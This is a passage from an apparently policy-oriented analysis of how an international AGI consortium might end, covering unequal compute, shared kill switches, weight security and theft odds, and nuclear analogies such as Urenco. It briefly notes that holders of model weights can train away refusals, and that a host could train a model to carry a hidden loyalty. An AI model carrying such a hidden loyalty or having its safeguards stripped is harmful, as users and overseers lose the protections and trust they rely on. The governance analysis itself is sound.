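The critic also doubts that China would want such an intrusive deal, because China is strong in many other industries and may not believe that a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive. One of the plan's authors replied that the side that is falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would want one more if China caught up. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement was harsher, describing the plan as the United States giving up part of its lead to gain time while expecting China to cheat.

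The author suggests in reply that members should agree to an equal endowment early, before anyone knows who will be ahead. If two states each have an even chance of ending up with 70% or 30%, a promise of 50% is worth having as insurance. Once one state is clearly ahead, it no longer needs the insurance and would be better off without the promise. To hold it to the agreement, the others would then need a penalty that still hurt the leader, or copies of the models that it could no longer take back.

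## The same models on unequal hardware

Even if the leading member keeps its promise and hands over identical models and know-how on the last day, it still has its data centres. Copying the models costs almost nothing, but two members can't both use the same chip at full capacity, and a few states have most of the chips.

### What extra chips buy

The simplest advantage of more compute is that a member can run more copies of the same model at once. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts American AI compute at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China's at 231,000 and that of the other six G7 countries together at 79,000. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of compute.) If each copy of the final model needed eight H100s, the United States could run about 135,000 copies, China 29,000 and the other G7 countries together fewer than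 10,000. If the model could do a professional's job, each state would in effect gain that many workers. The ratios matter more than the totals, because the paper's count must leave out most of the world's chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the global total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

The type of chip matters as well. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia GB300 chip can handle eight times as much work by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) as an older H200. The difference in peak speed is much smaller, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). When Epoch checked its estimate against a real model, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput. Two members with equal nominal compute might therefore run very different numbers of copies.

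A member can also use more compute on each problem, by letting the model reason for longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Suppose one attempt to find a flaw in a rival's computer network succeeds 2% of the time, and three states have enough compute for 75, 15 and 5 attempts. If the attempts are independent, their chances of finding at least one flaw are 78%, 26% and 10%. If a single attempt succeeded half the time, even the state with five attempts would have a 97% chance. Extra compute therefore helps most with hard problems, provided someone can recognise a good answer.

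Faster research on the model's successors is the advantage most likely to last, but it competes with other uses for the same chips. In Gan's model of AI development, a laboratory at full speed uses half its compute for research on stronger models, 5% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. A small state could speed up this research by cutting off its customers, but its hospitals and companies would go without the AI they had waited years to get.

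### How unevenly states share compute

Abecassis and colleagues put the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The American and Chinese figures match the shares of GPU cluster performance that Epoch AI reported for May 2025.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a newer estimate, which Epoch published in October 2026 using customs records and domestic production. In that estimate, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The two estimates use different methods, so they don't show that China's share fell from 15% to 10%. But the American share of new compute seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter reporting on Epoch's research, puts it at 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the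 first half of 2026.

China's total compute is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one based on counting chips and the other on what China's models would need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk was confident only that this was within a factor of ten. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a 2026 figure of 4.6 million from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, including about a million that Chinese users rent abroad. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. A treaty that divided compute between members would first have to settle how much each one had.

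National shares are also a poor guide to who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large systems are available remotely through cloud services. Ownership is another complication, since five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also notes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the laboratories building the most advanced models. A government that wanted to use its whole national share for research would have to take chips away from paying customers.

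The imbalance will probably last. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) expect the United States to keep its lead until 2030, although several economies in Asia and the Middle East plan large expansions. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15%, Europe 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%, leaving 69% for the United States.

### How long the same research would take

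Gan's model gives a rough idea of what these shares would mean for members that start with the same AI. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times as many chips double the speed. Compute doubles every six months, which alone would double research speed every twelve months. Better AI models also speed up research by helping with it.

Take the stretch between a model that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, Gan assumes, this takes 18 months. Let that be the time the largest state needs, and suppose that a smaller state starts from the same model, gives the same proportion of its chips to research and learns nothing from its rival. In *T* months, a state's total research is proportional to

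2^(T ÷ 12) − 1.

For the largest state this comes to 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83. A state with *k* times less compute works √k times more slowly, so it arrives when

2^(T ÷ 12) − 1 = √k × 1.83.

With a fifth of the compute (a 15% share against 75%), the right-hand side is 4.09 and *T* is about 28 months. With a fifteenth (5% against 75%), the right-hand side is 7.08 and *T* is about 36 months.

The gap in capability would be wider than these times suggest. When the largest state arrives, the state with a fifth of its compute would have done 45% of the necessary research but covered only 22% of the distance on Gan's capability scale, because most of the speed-up from better models comes late. The state with a fifteenth of the largest state's compute would have covered 11%.

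The square root is Gan's assumption, and nobody has established the right exponent. The next table varies the exponent while keeping the largest state at 18 months.

| Exponent on compute | Speed-up from four times the compute | Months with one fifth of the compute | Months with one fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 20.8 | 22.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 times | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 28.2 | 36.2 |
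| 0.75 | 2.8 times | 30.1 | 39.1 |
| 1 | 4 times | 31.0 | 40.4 |

If compute matters little for research, equal models come close to giving members an equal start. But once the exponent on compute is above one half, raising it further adds little delay, because every state's compute keeps growing. Within 14 months, a state with a fifth of the largest state's chips has as many as the largest state had at the beginning, so its delay can never exceed 14 months. For a state with a fifteenth, the limit is about 23 months.

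Growth therefore matters as much as the exponent. Stanford HAI reports that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it doubles about every seven months. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of six changes the smaller states' times only to 29 and 38 months. If their compute doubled every nine months while the largest state's still doubled every six, they would need 34 and 45 months.

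The example leaves out copying. In Gan's main case, the follower gets 81% of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Members that kept learning from each other would therefore arrive closer together than members that kept their work secret.

Members also gain by stockpiling chips before the sunset. Doubling its stock beforehand would cut the time a state needs from 28 months to 23.5 if it has a fifth of the largest state's compute, and from 18 months to 14.4 if it is the largest state. So even if an equal endowment did stop members from secretly training models, they would still have a reason to race for chips, which MacAskill's draft lets them buy.

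### Whether chips or ideas limit progress

How much these numbers matter depends on what limits AI research, which is disputed. Some people think the limit is mainly compute, both for training models and for the experiments that lead to better ones, while others think good ideas and skilled researchers matter more.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, calls compute "the most important ingredient" in AI development. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues that talent, data and better algorithms all matter, but that none of them helps without enough chips. It also argues that clever methods can't replace compute, because finding them takes many experiments, and a laboratory with more chips can run more of them. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with Chinese laboratories and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to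 China. But *2028* also reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories name compute as one of their main constraints.

The evidence that ideas and labour matter comes from developers that did better or worse than their hardware would suggest. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came close to the best models while spending less. They also cite Meta, which had plenty of compute and data but seemed to struggle, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, because its training data was carefully selected. These cases show that compute isn't the only thing that matters, but they don't show that a laboratory can stay at the front for long without it. Abecassis and colleagues still think that mid-sized countries need to pool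 their chips.

The American lead over China gives a more direct test. ServerNews, citing the Institute for Progress study, reports that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute, but the best Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. The small gap seems to favour ideas and labour, though the institute thinks that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, hides part of the American lead. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the institute estimates the lead would be about 13 months without distillation.

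Under Gan's square-root rule, a state with a sixteenth of the compute would lag by nearly 19 months. A lag of 13 months would require an exponent of about 0.28, and a lag of six and a half months would require about 0.13. The comparison is crude because the two countries did not start from the same model, and Gan's rule describes a period in which AI already does much of the research. Still, it suggests that the example above may exaggerate how far the smaller states would fall behind.

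How far China trails also depends on what researchers measure. Heffernan reports that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in Arena's rankings, where people vote for the answers they prefer. But a joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, was well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities. A government deciding whether it had lost ground would probably care more about the cyber result.

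Labour and compute are separate inputs to AI research today because researchers are people. If the model that states inherit from the consortium can do a researcher's job, a state with more chips can run more researchers as well as more experiments. In that case, someone who thinks labour is the bottleneck should expect compute to matter more after the consortium ends than it does now.

The exponent could still stay low, because useful ideas may become harder to find and some experiments take a fixed time however many chips a laboratory has. A lag that copying now keeps short could grow if a member stopped its rivals from querying its newest model, which would prevent distillation.

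### Dividing or limiting the chips

Members could also try to equalise their use of the models by agreeing on rules for compute. The next table applies Gan's square-root rule to three states that hold 75%, 15% and 5% of the world's chips. It ignores the remaining 5%. As before, the states start with the same model and do not learn from each other.

| Rule after the sunset | Months for the 75% state | Months for the 15% state | Months for the 5% state |
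|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18 | 28 | 36 |
| Everyone stops adding chips | 32 | 71 | 123 |
| No one may exceed the largest state's current stock | 32 | 36 | 42 |
| The three states divide their chips equally | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| The three states run one project with all their chips | 17 | 17 | 17 |

A freeze slows every state down, but it helps the largest state relative to the others. The largest state's lead over the second grows from 10 months to 39, because the others can no longer catch up by adding chips. It would therefore have little trouble accepting a freeze that the others would have good reason to refuse.

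Under a common ceiling, the largest state stops adding chips and the others keep building until they match it. Its lead over the second state then falls to just over four months. It might agree to the ceiling if it feared an accident and wanted more time for safety research, since it would still arrive first. It would be less willing if it thought others might secretly exceed the ceiling.

A limit on the size of each training run is easier to write but does much less for equality. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a compute cap as the basis for a moratorium on the most dangerous AI development, and MacAskill's draft also has a threshold for training runs. Under such a limit, a state with fifteen times the chips can still do fifteen times as many permitted runs and run fifteen times as many copies of the finished model.

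If chips were divided equally, all three states would reach the milestone together, after 23 months. The largest state would get there five months later than it otherwise would, and would have to give up more than half of its chips, many of which belong to private companies. It would probably agree only in return for a very large payment or under a serious threat.

A smaller transfer looks much more feasible. If the largest state gave five of its 75 points to the smallest, it would reach the milestone about 12 days later, while the smallest would get there five months sooner. The effects differ this much because the square root makes extra chips worth much more to a state that has few. Members could arrange the transfer as guaranteed time on the largest state's computers, and the companies that own them could receive rent. But the largest state could cut off that time in a dispute.

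Any allotment of compute also needs a unit of measurement. If members divided compute by peak speed, those with newer chips could still run far more copies of the models, as Epoch's comparison of the GB300 and the H200 suggests. Members would have to adjust the shares with every new generation of chips.

### Why the largest state would join a shared project

In the table, a shared project is the fastest arrangement for every state. But the largest state gains less than six weeks from it, while the second-largest gains more than eleven months and the smallest more than nineteen. If compute were all that mattered, the largest state would have little reason to share its results.

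Abecassis and colleagues propose pooling for this reason, though only among the "bridge powers", their term for mid-sized economies, and without the United States or China. They distinguish the cost of using a model, which rises with the number of users in each country, from the cost of developing it, which is the same however many countries use it. Partners can therefore save by paying for development once. They project that by 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion.

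Members of a former AGI consortium would already have a trained model, so a pool would mostly help them build its successor. To run their copies at scale, they would still need chips at home or guaranteed time on someone else's. The European Union plans five "Gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips. Abecassis and colleagues think that bridge powers could come close to the best models with resources like these, but that keeping up would probably take much more investment. They also want a partnership of bridge powers to rely as little as possible on compute that is in other countries or foreign-owned, since the owners could withdraw it.

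The United States might want partners for reasons other than their chips. In the Forethought note, MacAskill lists sharing the costs, gaining access to foreign researchers and securing the supply of chips. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue, and even a rich state might want to share that cost. States that make essential equipment could also threaten to withhold it or sell it to China, which gives some members far more influence than their share of compute would suggest. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that chip factories depend on.

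MacAskill suggests that the other democracies could also gain influence by buying as many chips as they can and promising to use them only in an international project. That might strengthen their position in the negotiations. It would also leave them better prepared to race if the talks failed, and the United States might not believe the promise.

These bargains would be easier to make before the consortium starts, when the United States would need the other members' consent to get an exclusive right. By the time the consortium ends, the United States would have the models and perhaps stockpiles of the equipment its partners once threatened to withhold.

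### Data centres on other members' territory

MacAskill would keep half of the project's compute in the United States and spread the rest across the other founding countries. The United States would get half partly to attract it as a member and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there and the supply is easier to expand.

The owner of a data centre abroad can control it remotely, so hosting one does not give a country the use of its chips. The host can, however, cut the power or seize the building. Giving every member the same models and know-how would make seizure more useful. Normally, a state that seized a foreign data centre would have chips but might lack a good model to run on them. A former consortium member would already have the weights, code and instructions, and could probably put the chips to work fairly quickly. This might reassure small members, but the owner would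 foresee it and might refuse to build there.

The owner might still accept if it could build faster abroad. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) models the returns on a data centre and finds that they depend most on how soon it gets power. It ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive locations. A one-year delay in getting power would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India, and would cost an American facility more than a doubling of electricity prices would. So American companies may build abroad anyway if power connections at home are slow. But they would choose countries they trusted not to seize anything, and those may not be the members that most need reassurance.

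Plan A proposes putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia to make each side's easier to destroy. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats the hosts as convenient locations, when they are sovereign states that would bargain for technology, security guarantees and a share of the profits. A host with a copy of the models would have an even stronger bargaining position, because it could run them on any hardware it seized.

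### Shared kill switches

A kill switch lets someone other than the owner shut down a data centre. MacAskill's draft proposes sharing kill switches among the founding members in case the United States tries to take full control after creating AGI. After the consortium ends, members could use similar switches to shut down data centres in a state that broke a limit on compute.

If any of the nine founders could use the switch alone, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so by mistake or for selfish reasons, the project would face about a 9% chance of a needless shutdown each year. If three founders had to agree and their mistakes were independent, the risk would fall below 0.01%. But a member that discovered a breakout would then need to persuade two others to act, and the United States could try to win over enough founders to prevent that.

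A state with most of the world's chips might let other states switch them off to avoid an attack on its data centres. MacAskill thinks some countries could threaten cyberattacks or missile strikes on American data centres if the United States pursued AGI alone. A switch would give those countries a less violent way to stop the project, and the United States might accept one in return for a promise not to attack. Inspectors would have to check that the switches worked and covered every large data centre, because a state could obey the rules at the facilities it had declared and keep others in reserve.

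In Plan A, each side could destroy the other's compute but would lose its own by doing so, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. Friedman doubts that this vulnerability would make the two sides more stable. In a crisis, each would have to decide quickly whether the other was about to act, and a state with chips hidden elsewhere would have less to lose by acting first.

Destroying the newer data centres under Plan A would not make members equal either. A state that had 75% of the compute when the deal began would still have 75% of what was left, and every member would still have its copy of the latest model to run on the remaining chips.

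## What spreads when every member holds a copy

While the exclusive right lasts, a consortium can keep its weights in a few guarded data centres. After the sunset, each member decides where to keep its copy, who can use it and how to modify it. A member with too few chips to train a successor still holds the consortium's final model, and a thief who takes that copy can run it on better hardware. The copies held by the members who gain least from them may therefore be as dangerous as any other.

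### How the copies get out

A member needs the weights wherever it runs the model. If ten members each received a copy and ran it in three data centres, a thief could steal the whole model from any of thirty sites. In MacAskill's draft, each founder holds at most an encrypted part of the weights, so a thief who robbed one founder would get nothing usable.

The number of insiders grows too. Suppose 200 people in one organisation can copy the weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of doing so for money, out of conviction or under blackmail. The chance of an inside theft is then about 2% a year. Ten members with the same staffing have 2,000 such people, which raises the chance to 18%. These numbers are invented, but with ten times as many insiders, better vetting would have to cut the risk per person tenfold to keep the total risk the same.

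Whoever has the weights can also remove the safeguards. A company that runs a model for its customers can train it to refuse dangerous requests and cut off people who keep making them. A member state with its own copy can train the refusals away, and it may have lawful reasons to do so. Its armed forces may want a model that plans attacks, and its health laboratories may want one that answers questions about pathogens. The endowment includes the methods the consortium used to produce the refusals, so the member's engineers will know what to undo. If someone later steals the model from that member, they may get the version without refusals.

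Members might also deliberately give the model to an ally or sell it, or a new government might ignore its predecessor's promises. A treaty can't prevent this even if it forbids it. In the extreme case, a member could publish the weights. Forethought's draft requires two-thirds of the vote to release them, but if every member held a copy, the most permissive member could release them alone.

The spread of models and know-how can't be reversed. *Intangible Threats* (Montiel, 2025), a short article about missile technology, points out that knowledge needs to be transferred only once, because the recipient can keep it, use it and pass it on. A supplier of reactor fuel has some hold over its customers because they will need more fuel, but model weights don't run out. Theft is also harder to detect, because stolen uranium leaves a gap in the accounts, while a thief who copies weights leaves the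 original file in place and the owner may not notice for months. If members discovered a dangerous flaw in the model a year after the consortium ended, they could correct their own copies but not the stolen ones. Even if they agreed to delete everything, no inspector could prove that nobody had kept a copy.

### The odds of at least one theft

If each of *n* holders has an independent yearly chance *p* of losing its copy, the chance that at least one does is

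1 − (1 − p)^n.

If *p* is 2%, the yearly risk is about 18% with ten holders and 55% with forty. Over five years, it rises to 64% and 98%, compared with just under 10% for a single holder. Nobody has measured *p*, so these figures show how the risk grows with the number of holders, not how large it is.

Thefts would probably not be independent, because members would inherit the same software for running the model, and a flaw in it might expose every copy at once. If such shared flaws account for half of each member's 2% yearly risk of theft, the yearly chance of at least one theft falls to about 10.5% with ten holders and 34% with forty, because thefts would tend to happen together. The lower chance is little reassurance, since a thief needs only one copy to have the model.

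Some members would also be better defended than others. Suppose nine of the ten have a yearly risk of 0.5% and the last has 15.5%, so that the average is still 2%. The chance of at least one theft in a year would be 4.4% among the nine alone and 19% with the last member included. Halving the weakest member's risk would cut the total to 12%, while halving the risk of each of the other nine would cut it only to 17%. The strong members would therefore do better to spend money on the weakest member's security before their own.

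Thieves choose their targets, but the formula also treats thefts as chance events. A state that fails to break into one member's data centre can try another's, so when some sites improve their defences, attackers turn to those that don't. However, some of the most capable potential thieves would be members themselves. If both the United States and China received the final model, neither would need to steal it, and the remaining attackers might be less skilled. Each country would still have reason to steal whatever the other built next.

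### What it takes to guard the weights

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines the five security levels usually used to rate this kind of protection. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, published a summary under the same title. The summary lists 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

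*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a system at security level 1 as able to fend off amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant for a developer that is a state's priority target. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first version of a standard for the top level, attackers at that level may have expertise years ahead of what is public. An AGI consortium's final model would be about as attractive a target as any state could find, so its holders would presumably need level 5.

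It is hard to say how close today's developers are because, as the speaker in the FAR.AI talk notes, this information is not public. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply a similar five-level scale to know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They think most leading developers may already take the measures needed at the lowest levels, and that an ordinary company could probably reach level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would change how an organisation works and might require help from government security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level in the United States, which would make little sense if American developers were already there.

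A consortium of governments would have an advantage over a company in protecting model weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing them. But governments differ greatly in how much help they can give. A small member could ask a stronger one to secure its data centre, but that would give a foreign security agency access to the facility that was supposed to make the small member independent.

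Members would also have to start preparing early. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any organisation that may need the higher levels to plan now for secure buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers, because these can take years. A member due to receive the weights in 2040 might have to begin building in 2035. From outside, a fortified data centre built to store and run the consortium's model would look a lot like one built to train a rival.

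Members could require each recipient to pass a security inspection before delivery. That seems the most useful single change to the rule, but it would give a leader reluctant to share a respectable reason to delay delivery to everyone else.

### Know-how spreads by other routes

Stolen weights are useful immediately, but a stolen training method can improve every later model for someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the weights an "immediate, deployable capability" and the method a "generative advantage". A criminal group would therefore want the weights, while a state with plenty of chips and mediocre models might prefer the method. A thief without chips could also sell the method to such a state.

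According to the same report, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, having methods two years ahead of public knowledge is roughly equivalent to having eight times as many chips. The advantage shrinks as other people make the same discoveries, so some ideas stay valuable for weeks and others for years.

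Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Twenty experts at a 2025 workshop for the RAND study rated spying through people, and other risks that do not involve hacking, as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Important ideas can also be short, and some participants thought the attention mechanism, the idea behind modern language models, could have leaked in an overheard phone call or at a party.

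Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know all of it. A consortium could work this way while it lasted, but an equal endowment requires it to reassemble the work and give all of it to every member. If members had rotated their staff so that each could use the package, many more people would also understand it. Both measures make the endowment useful to members, but they also make it easier to leak. The highest security levels also restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to, which would be difficult to enforce once the consortium had closed and its staff were looking for new jobs.

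Some know-how would be dangerous even without the consortium's weights. Techniques for improving a model after its initial training are often inexpensive, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use them to strengthen models that anyone can download. If a document describing such techniques leaked, people might use it to upgrade millions of existing copies. Anyone with access to the weights can also learn some of the methods that produced them.

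### Urenco and the centrifuge designs

Urenco enriches uranium for power stations, using centrifuges that can also enrich it for bombs. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up the company in the early 1970s under the Treaty of Almelo. According to Scheinman's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2004, reprinted from a 1981 essay), the treaty gave each partner equal access to the others' progress in centrifuge technology, which is fairly close to giving them all the same know-how.

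In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor linked to Urenco. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, including German ones he could see because the partners shared their work. The Carnegie Endowment reports that agents of Pakistan and Iraq stole Urenco technology in the 1970s and 1980s, and that it ended up in secret weapons programmes in those countries and elsewhere. Scheinman's introduction to the reprint mentions Khan's later black-market dealings with Libya and Iran. The partners' later security improvements could not recover the designs already taken.

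Khan might have stolen Dutch centrifuge designs even without a consortium, because the Netherlands had its own centrifuge work before Urenco. Sharing seems to have exposed the German designs too, by making them only as secure as a Dutch subcontractor's office. Each member of an AGI consortium would likewise be exposed to security failures at every other member's contractors. Members would also have less time to respond to a theft. Pakistan needed years to turn Khan's drawings into working centrifuges, but a thief can run stolen weights as soon as he has suitable computers.

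Joint control of Urenco also let one member restrict another's exports. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Urenco's enriched uranium to Brazil without restricting what Brazil did with the plutonium its reactors would produce. The Dutch government objected, and because Urenco's contracts needed the consent of all three partners, West Germany had to negotiate again. The revised agreement required Brazil to put the plutonium under international storage. Members of a former AGI consortium would have no such veto over one another's models, because each would hold its own copy instead of sharing ownership through a joint company.

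Urenco's partners later made it harder for any of them to leave with all the technology and know-how. The IAEA expert group report *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) describes how Urenco reorganised in 1993, putting plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany. A partner that withdrew could keep its national plant running, but would struggle to make new centrifuges or restart its own research. This is roughly the opposite of an equal endowment, which is meant to leave each member able to carry on alone.

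### What Eurochemic's members took home

Eurochemic is a closer match in purpose because it existed to spread know-how among its members. Thirteen European countries signed its founding convention in December 1957. According to the Historical Archives of the European Union's *European Company for the Chemical Processing of Irradiated Fuels*, it trained large numbers of specialists and opened a pilot plant at Mol in Belgium in 1966. The plant reprocessed spent reactor fuel, separating out the uranium and plutonium. Plutonium can be used in both reactors and bombs.

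Members were free to build their own plants, and the largest soon did. According to Eurochemic's own history, France and Germany left not long after the plant at Mol opened, to do industrial reprocessing themselves. The Mol plant could handle at most 60 tonnes of uranium a year and could not compete. It stopped operating in 1975.

Scheinman counts the company as a success by its own standards, since it gave its members the basis for an industry. He describes it leading to civilian reprocessing, not weapons, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that states can share dangerous know-how without using it for the worst purpose. But most of the members were allies, and a country that wanted a bomb would still have needed spent fuel and a plant of its own, both of which are fairly visible. The case is more informative about racing, since the members with the most resources used what they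 had learned to set up rivals, and the joint project could not survive the competition.

Scheinman argues that a joint reprocessing plant would do little to limit the spread of weapons if members could take the separated plutonium home and use it as they liked, subject only to inspection. His argument applies directly to the end of the consortium, because an equal endowment lets every member take the final model home.

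The IAEA group also concluded that wider access to sensitive technology raises the risk that it will spread. A well-guarded joint plant is safer than many scattered ones, inspectors with a fixed budget can watch a few large sites more closely, and staff from several countries watch each other. An AGI consortium would have these advantages until the sunset and lose most of them on the day it handed over the copies. The group also suggested planning for "continuity of safeguards" in case partners voluntarily dissolved a joint project. For AI, that could mean inspections of each member's security that continued after the exclusive right ended. Inspectors could check locks, networks and access records but, unlike with uranium, could not confirm that nothing had left.

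### The case for letting capability spread

Keeping the final model in one place is also dangerous, because whoever controls it may be able to dominate everyone else. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of publicly funded laboratories in several countries, partly so that if one failed or was captured, the others would not be defenceless. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups warns that a small group with exclusive access to powerful AI could use it to seize control of a state, and recommends sharing access among institutions that can check each other.

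Copies also help with defence, though how much depends on the threat. If a model can find flaws in computer networks, a government with the same model can find and repair flaws in its own networks before an attacker gets in. Copies help less against biological weapons, because an attacker might need only one dangerous pathogen, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and distribute it. Much of that work takes months however good the model is.

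These arguments support having several holders, but probably not as many as possible. A second or third state with large data centres could do a lot to restrain the leader. An eleventh member with a thousand chips could do little, and if each holder has a 2% chance of theft per year, its copy would raise the yearly chance of at least one theft from 18.3% to 19.9%. The copy would mainly protect that member against being cut off, and sealed or hosted access might provide some of the same protection.

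An equal endowment also spreads power among states but not within them. The copies would go to governments, and a president or a general might have exclusive use of one. A model that refused to help with an illegal seizure of power would be some protection, but a government with the weights could train that refusal away too. So while the rule could make it harder for one state to dominate the others, it could also make it easier for a leader to dominate a state. Members could limit that risk by giving their parliaments, courts and opposition parties some access to the model, but the international rule would not require it.

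### How much would spread anyway

The theft of a model matters less if anyone can soon download an equally good one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models (whose developers publish the weights) had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

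The gap for dangerous abilities may be larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts open models' lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, cautions that indices like Epoch's test models in simple standard setups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

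If outsiders were always four months behind, a stolen copy would give them little they could not soon have legally. If each of ten holders has a 2% yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in four months is only 6.5%. On that view, an equal endowment adds a modest amount of spread, and the spread that opponents of the rule worry about will happen through the market anyway.

But the market figure may not apply to an exclusive consortium. Open models are close behind because companies outside the leading laboratories are free to train large models, which an exclusive consortium would forbid. Open developers also learn from published research and by distillation, and a consortium that kept its research secret and sold no access would stop both.

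A rough estimate of the lag is possible under such a ban. Suppose outsiders may train models with up to 10^27 operations, the threshold in MacAskill's draft, and the consortium's final model took a hundred times as many. If better methods continue to halve the compute needed every eight months, outsiders will match the final model after

8 × log₂(100) ≈ 53 months.

This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Outside research might slow down without large experiments to learn from, and a falling threshold like MAGIC's would delay outsiders further. But the delay would be shorter if the consortium's methods leaked, or if the ban lapsed at the sunset and large companies resumed training. The table shows the chance of at least one theft before outsiders catch up, again assuming an independent 2% yearly risk for each holder.

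| Lag of the best open model | One holder | Ten holders | Forty holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (the 2026 average) | 0.7% | 6.5% | 24% |
| 7 months (cyber capabilities) | 1.2% | 11% | 38% |
| 53 months (large runs banned) | 8.6% | 59% | 97% |

The better a consortium is at preventing spread while it lasts, the more spread it causes by giving every member the same models and know-how when it ends. If its models were barely ahead of open ones, sharing them would add little to what was already available.

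Without the rule, members that received nothing might build their own models, perhaps in a hurry and with worse security. Scheinman argues that denying states a technology cannot work as a long-term policy against proliferation, because they will not hold back forever. Suppose the other members took three years to build their models and only the leader held the final model in the meantime. The chance of a theft during those years would be about 6%, compared with 45% if ten members had received copies at the start. Once the other nine had built comparable models, there would be ten holders either way.

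## Arrangements that give members less than a full copy

Each full copy of a consortium's final model is another that could be stolen, and a member with few chips can make little use of its own copy. Members might therefore accept part of a copy, the use of someone else's, or payment for going without. Under all of these arrangements, one party can cut another off, and governments will care a great deal about who has that power.

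### Using a model that someone else runs

With hosted access, a member sends requests to another party's data centre and gets answers back. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access or switch the model off. Once someone downloads the weights, the host loses all of these powers over that copy.

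These powers make hosted access good at limiting proliferation but unattractive to weaker members. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a state that controls the model could degrade the service, hold back the best capabilities or copy the data that foreign users send. Public services would be especially exposed, because citizens can't opt out of their tax office the way a company can change supplier.

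A copy also lets a member inspect the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists outside scrutiny as a benefit of open weights, along with spreading the capacity to develop and govern AI beyond a few countries and laboratories. A member with only hosted access can test the model's answers, but it can't examine the weights for signs that the host trained the model to have a hidden loyalty.

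*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) considers two ways for an American-led project to share a model with its allies. The project could run the model centrally for users in every participating country, or it could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users. Local copies would respond faster, but inspectors would have to make sure that no licensee passed on the weights or trained the model to do something dangerous. Belfield compares the licensing arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships fuel to inspected power stations.

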